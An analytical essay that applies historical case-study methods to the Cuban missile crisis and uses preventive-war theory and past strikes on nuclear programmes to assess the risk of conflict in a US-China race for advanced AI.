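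Neustadt and May's second exercise is to list the likenesses and differences between the present and past situations. If people couldn't name at least three of each, May advised more discussion. Kennedy's advisers compared an air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Like Pearl Harbor, the strike would have been a surprise attack from the air on an island. But Japan was starting a war of conquest, the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into Cuba secretly, and in 1962 the other side had nuclear weapons. Listing three of each doesn't show which ones matter. The surprise mattered morally to Kennedy and helped turn him against an immediate strike, but it was irrelevant that both targets were on islands.

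In *process tracing*, the researcher goes further, breaking an explanation into steps and asking what evidence each step should have left behind. Some of this evidence provides what political scientists call a "hoop test", which the explanation has to pass through to survive. If a letter changed a leader's mind, for example, the leader must have received it before deciding. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true, such as a diary entry in which the leader gives the letter as the reason. Failing a hoop test counts heavily against an explanation, but failing to find a smoking gun counts much less, since most leaders don't keep such diaries.

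Alexander George and Andrew Bennett, in their 2005 book *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, recommend asking the same questions of every case. For crises between great powers, these could be:

1. What did each side expect to lose by waiting?
2. What did each side know about the other's forces and intentions?
3. How did each side signal, and how did the other interpret it?
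4. Who could start the shooting without the leader's approval, and how long did leaders have to decide?
5. What did each side give up to end the crisis, and who knew about it?

Without a fixed list of what to examine in each crisis, an analyst might study the compromises of 1962 and the railway timetables of 1914, and conclude that compromise prevents war. To test that conclusion, the analyst also needs to know what compromises governments offered in 1914.

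### The crisis in brief

- **14 October.** An American U-2 spy plane photographs missile sites in western Cuba. Kennedy sees the evidence two days later.
- **22 October.** Kennedy reveals the discovery on television and announces a naval quarantine, which begins on 24 October.
- **26 October.** Khrushchev sends a letter implying that an American promise not to invade Cuba would be enough to settle the matter.
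- **27 October.** A second letter also demands the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Soviet forces shoot down a U-2 over Cuba and kill its pilot. Another U-2 strays over the Soviet Union, and American ships force the submarine B-59 to the surface. That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, meets the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.
- **28 October.** Khrushchev agrees to dismantle the missile sites.
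- **1 December.** The last Soviet nuclear warheads leave Cuba.

Most accounts end on 28 October. But the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, shows that Moscow at first meant to leave its short-range nuclear weapons on the island and eventually train Cubans to use them. Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, came to think Fidel Castro was too unpredictable an ally for this plan. On 22 November he told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had probably made up, forbade the transfer.

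### What Kennedy's advisers did not know

| Subject | What they believed in October 1962 | What later evidence showed | When it emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | About 10,000, as McNamara later recalled the CIA's estimate | Almost 43,000 | By 1992 |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | Probably none | 98 | 1992 |
| Submarine B-59 | An ordinary submarine | It carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain may have called for it | 1995 to 2002 |
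| U-2 over Siberia | Nobody at the top knew of the flight until it was nearly over | Soviet fighters had chased it, and nuclear-armed American fighters had gone to meet it | Exact route in 2008 |
| Missiles in Turkey | Most advisers thought there was no trade | Robert Kennedy had promised their removal | Partly in 1969, more fully in 1989 |

The figure of 98 tactical warheads, meant for use on or near a battlefield, is well supported. It consists of 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs. Another 36 warheads for medium-range missiles and 24 for longer-range missiles that never arrived bring the total to 158. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, reaches the same total by adding 90 warheads on one ship to 68 on another. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* gives 162, about 90 of them tactical. The extra four may be the torpedoes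 on four Soviet submarines, which were never on the island.

The two counts together also suggest when the tactical warheads came ashore. The first ship arrived on 4 October with 54 tactical warheads and 36 warheads for medium-range missiles. The second ship brought the other 44 tactical warheads, reaching Cuba on 23 October according to Norris and on 25 October according to the National Security Archive. Soviet troops unloaded these 44 on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, so the number ashore was still rising while American officers prepared an invasion.

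The accounts disagree about whether American officials believed warheads had reached Cuba. Norris writes that McNamara and others doubted that any had arrived. The National Security Archive says planners assumed the warheads for the larger missiles were there and discounted only the tactical ones. American intelligence found no warheads of any kind. Analysts also mistook the cruise missiles, which could have destroyed the American base at Guantanamo Bay, for conventional coastal defences.

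It is harder to settle whether Soviet commanders in Cuba could have used the tactical weapons on their own authority. They had the means. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, said in 1992 that they also had permission if the Americans landed. The written order he produced was a draft that the defence minister had never signed, though Gribkov and other veterans said the minister had given the order orally. On 27 October Moscow expressly forbade any use of these weapons without its approval. The National Security Archive takes the ban as indirect evidence that commanders had thought they were free to fire, and concludes that they would very probably have done so. But a nervous government could have sent the same order as a precaution. Radchenko and Zubok, whom Haas (2023) quotes in *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis*, doubt that the commanders had such authority.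 An invasion would have been far more dangerous than Washington supposed, but nobody knows whether it would have led to nuclear war.

Even a single witness can give two different figures. Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the medium-range missiles, reported in about December 1962 that all 24 launchers could have fired on 27 October. Norris cites him as the source for only six to eight missiles being operational on 28 October. Statsenko may have been counting different things, since a launcher can be ready well before its missile has fuel and a warhead. He also had a reason to tell his superiors that his division had finished early.

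#### The submarine

The story of B-59 is less certain than most retellings suggest. American ships dropped small explosive charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Washington sent the Soviet foreign ministry a description of the signal, but the submarine commanders later told interviewers they had never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The commanders also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack put a hole in their submarine.

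Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the submarine was still under water and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said the incident happened after B-59 had surfaced that night, when American aircraft were flying low overhead with searchlights and firing past the boat. In his version, Savitsky thought the war had begun and called for a dive and the torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the ladder. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down.

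Orlov did not witness the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was not aboard. Arkhipov was there, and the National Security Archive (2022) has published the talk he gave about it in 1997. He confirmed that Savitsky was blinded and shocked, and said that a captain in that position could have dived and believed himself at war. But he didn't mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only in reference to a newspaper headline. There is good evidence that a frightened captain had a nuclear weapon, but much weaker evidence that he ordered its use and that one man stopped him.

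#### The stray plane

Documents from the time provide a firmer account of the U-2 flight. Captain Charles Maultsby left Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time on 27 October to collect air samples near the North Pole, which were used to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon he crossed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and two American fighters with nuclear-armed missiles took off to guide him home.

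McNamara heard about the missing plane at 1.41 p.m. and told the president four minutes later. By then Maultsby had already left Soviet airspace and was gliding home without fuel. The National Security Archive (2008) says the plane had been missing for an hour and a quarter before anyone told them, but the times it lists give a delay of about an hour and forty minutes. An Air Force general later remembered McNamara shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The hotline did not exist until 1963, which is a good reason to prefer a log from the time to a vivid memory.

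Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could "easily" have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy didn't know about the flight over Soviet territory, so he could not have called it off.

### From firmness to a concealed trade

In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis. In it, an unnamed official accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had favoured trading away American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy had by then secretly agreed to remove those missiles. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) describes how the press came to carry the story that firmness alone had worked.

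The Kennedy administration worked to conceal the missile trade. Kennedy misled former presidents about it, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts. Khrushchev tried to confirm the arrangement in a private letter on 28 October (Khrushchev 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*), but Robert Kennedy rejected a written record. When the United States removed the Jupiters in 1963, the State Department told its embassies to discourage any comparison with Cuba, according to the National Security Archive.

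The truth about the American missiles in Turkey came out in stages. In *Thirteen Days*, a memoir published in 1969, after his death, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no trade, but that the missiles will probably be gone soon anyway. In 1982, former advisers acknowledged in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that there had been a secret assurance, but insisted that it could not be a "deal". At a conference in Moscow in 1989, John Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen confessed that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal, and that he had removed this when he edited the memoir.

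Dobrynin's cable from the night of the meeting, reproduced by the National Security Archive, supports Sorensen on the substance. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey were not an insurmountable obstacle, that removing them would take four or five months, and that the president could say nothing about it in public. The accounts still differ on who knew about this assurance. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people knew besides him and his brother, while Sorensen remembered six and McGeorge Bundy listed nine.

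The lesson people drew from the crisis changed as these disclosures came out. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had praised Kennedy's handling of the Soviets as "brilliantly controlled". By 1986 McNamara was challenging the whole idea of crisis management, according to the Cold War International History Project (2024). *Seconds from Midnight*, The American Scholar's review of a newer history, sets out to debunk the "myth that skilled diplomacy saved the world". Someone who applied the early lesson to AI would advise Washington to threaten, concede nothing and expect Beijing to back down, relying on a record from which Kennedy's own staff had removed the concession.

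### Tracing Khrushchev's decision

Process tracing suggests that "the secret trade worked" is too simple an explanation, as is "firmness worked". The offer on Turkey could have persuaded Khrushchev to retreat only if he knew about it before he decided.

The notes of the Soviet leadership's meeting on 28 October, in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), record Khrushchev's words "We agree to dismantle the missile installations" near the beginning. Dobrynin's message comes up only in the continuation of the meeting. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) concludes that Khrushchev had already decided to give in because he feared escalation, partly on evidence that the United States was preparing for war. Dobrynin's report, with its warning of war, then made him hurry.

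The notes are brief and give no times, and their numbered items are out of order, so this is strong evidence but not proof. A simple calculation shows how much it should change an analyst's mind:

*odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the explanation is false)*

Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the offer caused the decision, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of finding notes in this order if the offer did not cause it and a 20 per cent chance if it did. The odds then fall from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 20 per cent. These figures are invented, and another analyst could choose different ones, but each would have to defend their choice.

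The offer still shows that Kennedy was willing to give up the missiles in Turkey, and he might have gone further. In 1987 his former secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed a plan for the United Nations to propose the trade publicly if Khrushchev held out, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *JFK Was Ready to Trade, Didn’t Have To*. Kennedy gave a different impression on 29 October 1962, when he told two military chiefs that he had decided to begin air strikes the following day. Neither piece of evidence is strong, because Rusk spoke 25 years after the event and Kennedy had reason to sound tough in front of officers who had wanted to attack. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds that the documents establish a "hedged promise" on Turkey but can't show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had not retreated.

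So the old lesson was partly right. American military pressure probably helped frighten Khrushchev into giving way. But Kennedy was frightened too, and had a concession ready. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, some events that could have started a war were outside both men's control.

### What a single crisis can establish

Kennedy told his brother during the crisis that the risk of nuclear war was "between one in three and even". Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that nothing historians have found since lowers that estimate. B-59 and the tactical warheads suggest there was more danger than Kennedy knew. But the evidence that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before he heard the offer, and that Kennedy might have accepted a public trade, suggests there was less. One crisis that ended peacefully can't show whether the true risk was 50 per cent or 5 per cent.

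Nobody can rerun October 1962 without Arkhipov, or with an air strike on the first day. Even if Savitsky had fired his torpedo and sunk an American ship, a general nuclear war would have depended on several more decisions. Anyone who calls the outcome lucky is assuming that enough of those decisions would have gone wrong.

Knowing the ending also distorts judgement. Kennedy's quarantine looks wise because the Soviet Union backed down. If it had led to a nuclear explosion at sea, the same decision would look reckless, even though he would have made it with the same information. Neustadt and May treated the crisis as their main success story in 1986, before most of the evidence on the warheads, the submarine and the trade was public. Their praise for the way Kennedy's advisers tested analogies may well still hold, since it concerns how the advisers reasoned, but it doesn't show that good reasoning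 prevented war.

Survivorship bias also affects the record, since a crisis that destroyed Washington and Moscow would have left few archives and few historians. Near misses are useful because we can observe them even when no disaster follows. Two American spy planes and a Soviet submarine all got into serious trouble on the same day in 1962, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the superpowers tightly controlled their forces.

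A single case can also rule out explanations. Maultsby's flight contradicts Schlesinger's picture of precise control, because Kennedy couldn't have been calibrating something he knew nothing about. The crisis also can't have ended because Kennedy refused every concession, since he didn't refuse them all. Both conclusions require only evidence that a necessary step in the explanation was missing. They don't depend on comparisons with other crises or guesses about what would have happened if Arkhipov had been absent.

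### How writers on AI use the crisis

Recent arguments about AI draw on different versions of this history. Brookings, which uses the crisis to argue against letting AI decide on nuclear war, includes both the offer on Turkey and the submarines' torpedoes. But it says American intelligence learned in 1962 that tactical nuclear weapons were on their way to Cuba, when the declassified files show that American intelligence detected none. The mistake weakens Brookings' case, because any adviser, human or machine, who recommended air strikes would have done so without knowing about the weapons most likely to be used against an invasion.

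Rendall and colleagues cite Cuba as a case in which a state risked nuclear war to deny its rival a decisive advantage. The tapes support only part of this claim. Kennedy did accept a risk of war, but his defence secretary didn't think the missiles conferred any advantage. If Kennedy was mainly protecting the credibility of a public warning, the closest parallel in AI would be a president who had publicly warned China against something, such as AI attacks on power grids, and then saw China do it anyway. Siobhan Kennedy's concern about accidents is better supported, since Maultsby's flight was the kind of accident that a rival could have mistaken for an attack.

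The historian Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution draws a recent comparison with the Cuban missile crisis in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). He warns that a "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" could be the most dangerous moment of a new cold war. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Ferguson argues that China, which is behind in AI and fears an American cyberattack, may try to seize control of the company before it falls further behind. China might not need to invade, and could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Ferguson concludes that the two countries should negotiate limits on AI, as the superpowers eventually did on nuclear weapons.

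Ferguson is right that Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. But he doesn't mention the trade over Turkey, the submarine B-59 or the tactical warheads, most of which would support his argument. Kennedy made a concession in the trade to get out of the crisis, and B-59 shows how little a president may control once a crisis has begun. Ferguson's argument that China might act out of fear also has a precedent in 1962. According to the National Security Archive, files on Operation Mongoose, the covert American campaign against Castro, led scholars to take more seriously the Soviet claim that the missiles were there to defend Cuba. Radchenko and Zubok likewise find that Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba, though they also stress his resentment of American power in Europe.

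Neustadt and May's second list shows where the comparison is weaker. Like the Cuban crisis, a Taiwan crisis would involve an island about a hundred miles from one of the two powers, a rival that feels threatened, and a confrontation at sea, but the differences are more important. In 1962 the United States wanted Soviet weapons off the island, whereas China claims Taiwan itself. The United States also imposed the quarantine on Cuba, but in Ferguson's scenario China would restrict shipping and Washington would have to decide whether to challenge it. Khrushchev could end the crisis by shipping his missiles home, but TSMC's factories can't be moved, so a compromise over Taiwan would have to settle who controls them.

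## Comparing the balance of power and fears of losing it

Ferguson expects trouble over Taiwan because China is behind in AI and may fall further behind. Historians have made a similar argument about Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914. But this argument doesn't explain why the two states would fight rather than make a deal. War harms both sides, so a state that is growing stronger should be able to offer its worried rival something both would prefer to fighting.

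In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon explained why such an offer can fail. The problem arises from a *power shift*, an expected change in the balance of power that benefits one side and worries the other. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger, nobody can make it keep the promise. Its rival may therefore attack, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) showed that the danger is greatest when power shifts quickly, because the rising state can concede only so much before the change takes place.

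### A worked example

Suppose two states want the same territory, which yields benefits worth 1 a year. Each state values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's, the following year's at 0.81 times, and so on, so owning the territory for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. If they fight, the winner keeps the territory for good, and the fighting reduces each side's payoff by *c*. One state is declining, with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war fought this year but only a 20 per cent chance from next year onwards.

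Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − c, or 6 − c, to the declining state. Fighting next year would be worth 2 − c. In the most generous peace possible, the rival lets it have the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rival offers only what the declining state could win by fighting, and nothing at all if fighting would cost more than it gained. Peace is therefore worth at most:

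*1 + 0.9 × max(0, 2 − c)*

If war costs 1, fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state and peace is worth at most 1.9, so it attacks. If war costs 6, fighting is worth 0 and peace can be worth 1, so it holds back. The state switches from attacking to holding back when the cost of war reaches 5.

Even the less destructive war would leave both states worse off than a deal could. Suppose the rival offered the whole territory this year and half its benefits in every later year. The declining state would get 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the rival 4.5, whereas a war that reduced each side's payoff by 1 would give them 5 and 3. But next year the rival could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from a war, compared with 5 from keeping its promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it rejects the deal and attacks.

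A power shift that causes a war when it happens all at once can pass peacefully when it is spread over eight years. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60 to 20 per cent by five points a year, fighting in the first year is still worth 5, but waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. One year's benefits just make up for that year's loss of strength, and the same is true in each of the following years.

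The declining state may also be unsure whether the shift will happen. If it doesn't, the state keeps its 60 per cent chance of winning, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 when war costs 1. If the shift has a probability *p*, peace is worth up to 5.5 − 3.6*p*. Fighting is worth 5, so the state does better by fighting once *p* is above 0.5 ÷ 3.6, or about 14 per cent. The results are very different when war costs more.

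| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Chance of a power shift above which fighting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2 | 4 | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 44% |
| 5 or more | 1 or less | Fighting never pays |

A government that thinks war would do it little damage might therefore attack over a danger it considers unlikely, while one that expects a very damaging war should hold back even if its decline is certain. The example is simplified in assuming that both states know the odds, that neither bluffs, and that they fight over everything at once. Most real attempts to prevent a power shift since 1945 have been much smaller, and many were air raids on a few buildings.

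### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A country that builds a nuclear bomb can change the balance of power within a few years, and its rivals often know beforehand that it is building one. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases since 1941 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. He does not total the attacks that states considered and then abandoned, but he describes seven pairs of countries in which this happened. He also discusses the few cases in which the target already had nuclear weapons.

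| | Target had no nuclear weapons | Target had nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack made | More than a dozen, including Allied raids on a plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44; Israel on Iraq, 1981; Israel on Syria, 2007 | Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed |
| Attack considered | United States on China, early 1960s; Egypt on Israel, 1967; Soviet Union on South Africa, 1970s; India on Pakistan, 1980s; Pakistan on India, 1984; South Korea on North Korea, 1991; United States on North Korea, 1994 | Some Americans urged strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s; Soviet Union on China, 1969; Libya on Israel, 1981 |

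Most of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun for other reasons. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found only two peacetime strikes from 1941 to January 2012, both by Israel. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 (BESA Center, *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, 2025).

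#### China, 1963–64 and 1969

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the Kennedy administration considered options including tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. State Department planners were calmer, and argued that a few Chinese bombs would change little because American forces were so much stronger. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

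In the worked example's terms, the planners expected a small power shift and a war that might cause heavy losses, so there was little reason to attack. But Kennedy took the danger more seriously than they did, and nobody knows what he would have decided if he had lived.

The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear programme in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had few ways of delivering one to a distant city. The Soviet Union had far more to fear from a neighbour with a growing arsenal than the United States had when it considered a strike five years earlier, but it did not attack either. China agreed to talks that autumn, and it is hard to tell how much of the Soviet talk of an attack reflected a real plan and how much was meant to pressure China into negotiating.

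#### Iraq, 1981, and Iran, 2025

Israel had better reasons to expect success when it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981, because Iraq had concentrated its nuclear programme in one place and was busy fighting Iran. Fuhrmann reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel also feared an extremely large shift in power. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost.

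Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, but Israel attacked it because of what it believed Iraq would later do with it. That is an uncomfortable precedent for a general-purpose technology such as AI. Analysts still disagree about whether the raid worked. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France, Iraq's main supplier, refused to help again. But the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that such attacks can push a weapons programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

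Iran is a useful test because Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote about it 13 years before Israel attacked in 2025. They thought a strike was less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and partly because Iran had spread its programme over many sites. The first reason no longer applied after the two countries fired missiles at each other in 2024. Israel had also weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, so it could expect to lose less in an attack. Iran's facilities were still dispersed, and one was inside a mountain, but the United States joined in with heavier bombs. An analyst who had assumed Iran would always be hard to attack would have missed how much Israel's expected losses had changed.

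#### What the record can support

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) finds that fear of military retaliation did not explain why states held back from attacking nuclear programs. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use a future bomb or become more aggressive. This seems to contradict the worked example, in which a high enough cost always prevents war. But the paper's data cover targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and Iraq or Syria could retaliate far less than China or the United States could today.

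The right-hand column of the table is therefore more relevant to a conflict over AI between Washington and Beijing. No great power has attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival, though people in or near government in two of them wanted to. Three abandoned ideas and a few missiles that missed are too little evidence to estimate the likelihood of such an attack as a percentage. Governments also keep such plans secret, so there may have been others.

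### When a state might attack over AI

In spring 2025, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the framework's four variables from a later version of the study. Each variable has a counterpart in the worked example.

| Variable | In the worked example | For AI |
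|---|---|---|
| Character of the power shift | The fall from 60 to 20 per cent, and its speed | Would AGI bring a sudden and lasting military lead? |
| Effectiveness of preventive action | Victory settles the matter for good | Would an attack stop a rival's programme or only delay it? |
| Cost of preventive action | *c* | Would the rival retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons? |
| Belief that conflict is inevitable | The stronger rival offers only what fighting would win | Would the leading state use AGI to make excessive demands? |

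Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from this that although experts naturally want to tell governments how powerful AI may become, a government that believes them has more reason to attack.

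Burdette and Demelash also find that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to launch a preventive attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. Most public discussion concerns the opposite case, in which China attacks because the United States is about to win. The worked example suggests one reason for their result. Suppose the country with AGI has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now, which will fall to 50 per cent when its rival catches up. It would gain by fighting at any cost below 8. A country that is behind, whose chance will fall from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, would gain only at a cost below 2. The country that is behind may be more desperate, but it has less to gain from fighting because it would probably lose.

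The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. It had few bombs at first, Soviet troops could have advanced into Western Europe, and American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb to take longer than it did. A country with AGI might face similar limits. But it might also know much more about its rival's progress than Washington did in 1949, and so know how soon it would lose its lead.

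Small attacks are harder to rule out than wars. If war costs 5 in the original example, the declining state has nothing to gain by starting one, but stopping the power shift would still be worth 0.9. A secret cyberattack with a one-in-ten chance of stopping the shift would be worth trying if it cost less than 0.09. This is why a government might sabotage a rival's data centre even though it would never bomb one. The calculation holds only if the rival can't identify the attacker or chooses not to escalate.

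The leading country might remove the motive if it could credibly promise not to abuse its advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, because the usual international pressures would no longer work once it had that advantage. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI. Developers would instruct it never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to create a version without this rule. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. If it did, it would weaken the main cause of war in Fearon's theory. But Beijing would have to inspect an American system closely enough to trust it, and Washington would have to give up control over its most powerful technology.

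### Whether AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence

All of this assumes that AGI could greatly shift the balance of power between nuclear-armed states. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that it probably couldn't. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons do. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet nobody can safely invade it. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemy's. Fearon compares conflict in that period to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more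 about the outcome can outbid the side with more tanks. So even if AGI made the American economy several times larger, the United States would gain little ability to conquer China or dictate to it on vital matters.

AGI could change this only by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing a nearly perfect defence. The attacker in a first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, without having tested the whole operation. If the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be about 13 per cent (0.99^200). The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, or by moving missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

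A different weakness of missile defence is that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a country facing a perfect defence could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities along the routes drug traffickers use. Worries about American missile defences seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

The calculation for a first strike depends heavily on the 200 chances being independent. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, so the attacker would need one large success instead of 200 small ones. Fearon answers that countries can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed codes, and that the disruption would be temporary unless physical attacks followed. He has no answer to an AI that could reliably brainwash generals and presidents, but thinks nuclear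 weapons might not be the biggest worry in that case.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* challenges Fearon on timing, arguing that nuclear weapons probably only give a country time to improve its defences, and that without comparable AI it will not improve them fast enough. Fearon can reply that the attacker faces delays too, because even a brilliant design for finding submarines requires factories, sensors at sea and trained crews. The disagreement therefore depends on whether hiding weapons will stay cheaper and quicker than finding them. It has for most of the nuclear age, and Fearon's examples of decoys and smuggling are good reasons to expect this to continue. They are less reassuring about any particular year, since a country could be vulnerable for a while before its countermeasures are ready.

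Fearon accepts that AGI could still cause serious trouble. Better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Countries may also build more nuclear weapons, or handle them more dangerously, to make sure they can retaliate. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

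#### Why belief may be enough

In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what it can do. The worked example supports Mueller, since every number in it is an expectation. If Chinese leaders expected to lose little from a limited attack and saw a 20 per cent chance that American AI would neutralise their deterrent, they would be no less likely to attack if the true chance were close to zero.

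Mueller nevertheless does not expect the AI race to lead to war. His definition of AGI is more demanding than most because it includes the ability to improve itself. He thinks such a system won't appear before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread through armed forces and economies. An attack would require both a strong motive and a failure of deterrence, and leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky. China might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal or copy the results and use them better, which would give it little reason to attack American laboratories.

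He groups the ways of preventing an attack into three kinds. A state can protect its AI programme, so that an attack is less likely to work. It can threaten retaliation, so that attacking would do the attacker more harm. Or it can offer reassurance and rewards, such as shared technology, so that peace is worth more to its rival. These methods can conflict, because a country that makes its data centres invulnerable can't also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed.

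Retaliation works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace, so Mueller recommends better ways of identifying attackers. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. A government can easily follow this advice, but companies raise money by making such claims in announcements that Beijing can also read.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage any country's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. It calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading an AI system during training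 to physically damaging a data centre. Knowing this, no country would dare to race for a monopoly.

The leading country can't credibly promise to behave well once it has superintelligence. Their proposal addresses this commitment problem by having the country's rivals make sure it never gets there alone.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is to be true if the earlier ones are. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though the roles could be reversed.

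| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States will back down and not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. Someone persuaded by Fearon would lower the first estimate, since China has less to fear if it has a secure deterrent. Delaney notes that the claims also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

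In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr summarises the objections that he and two RAND colleagues made in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argue that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might also be able to block the attack. They think the worst problem is that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

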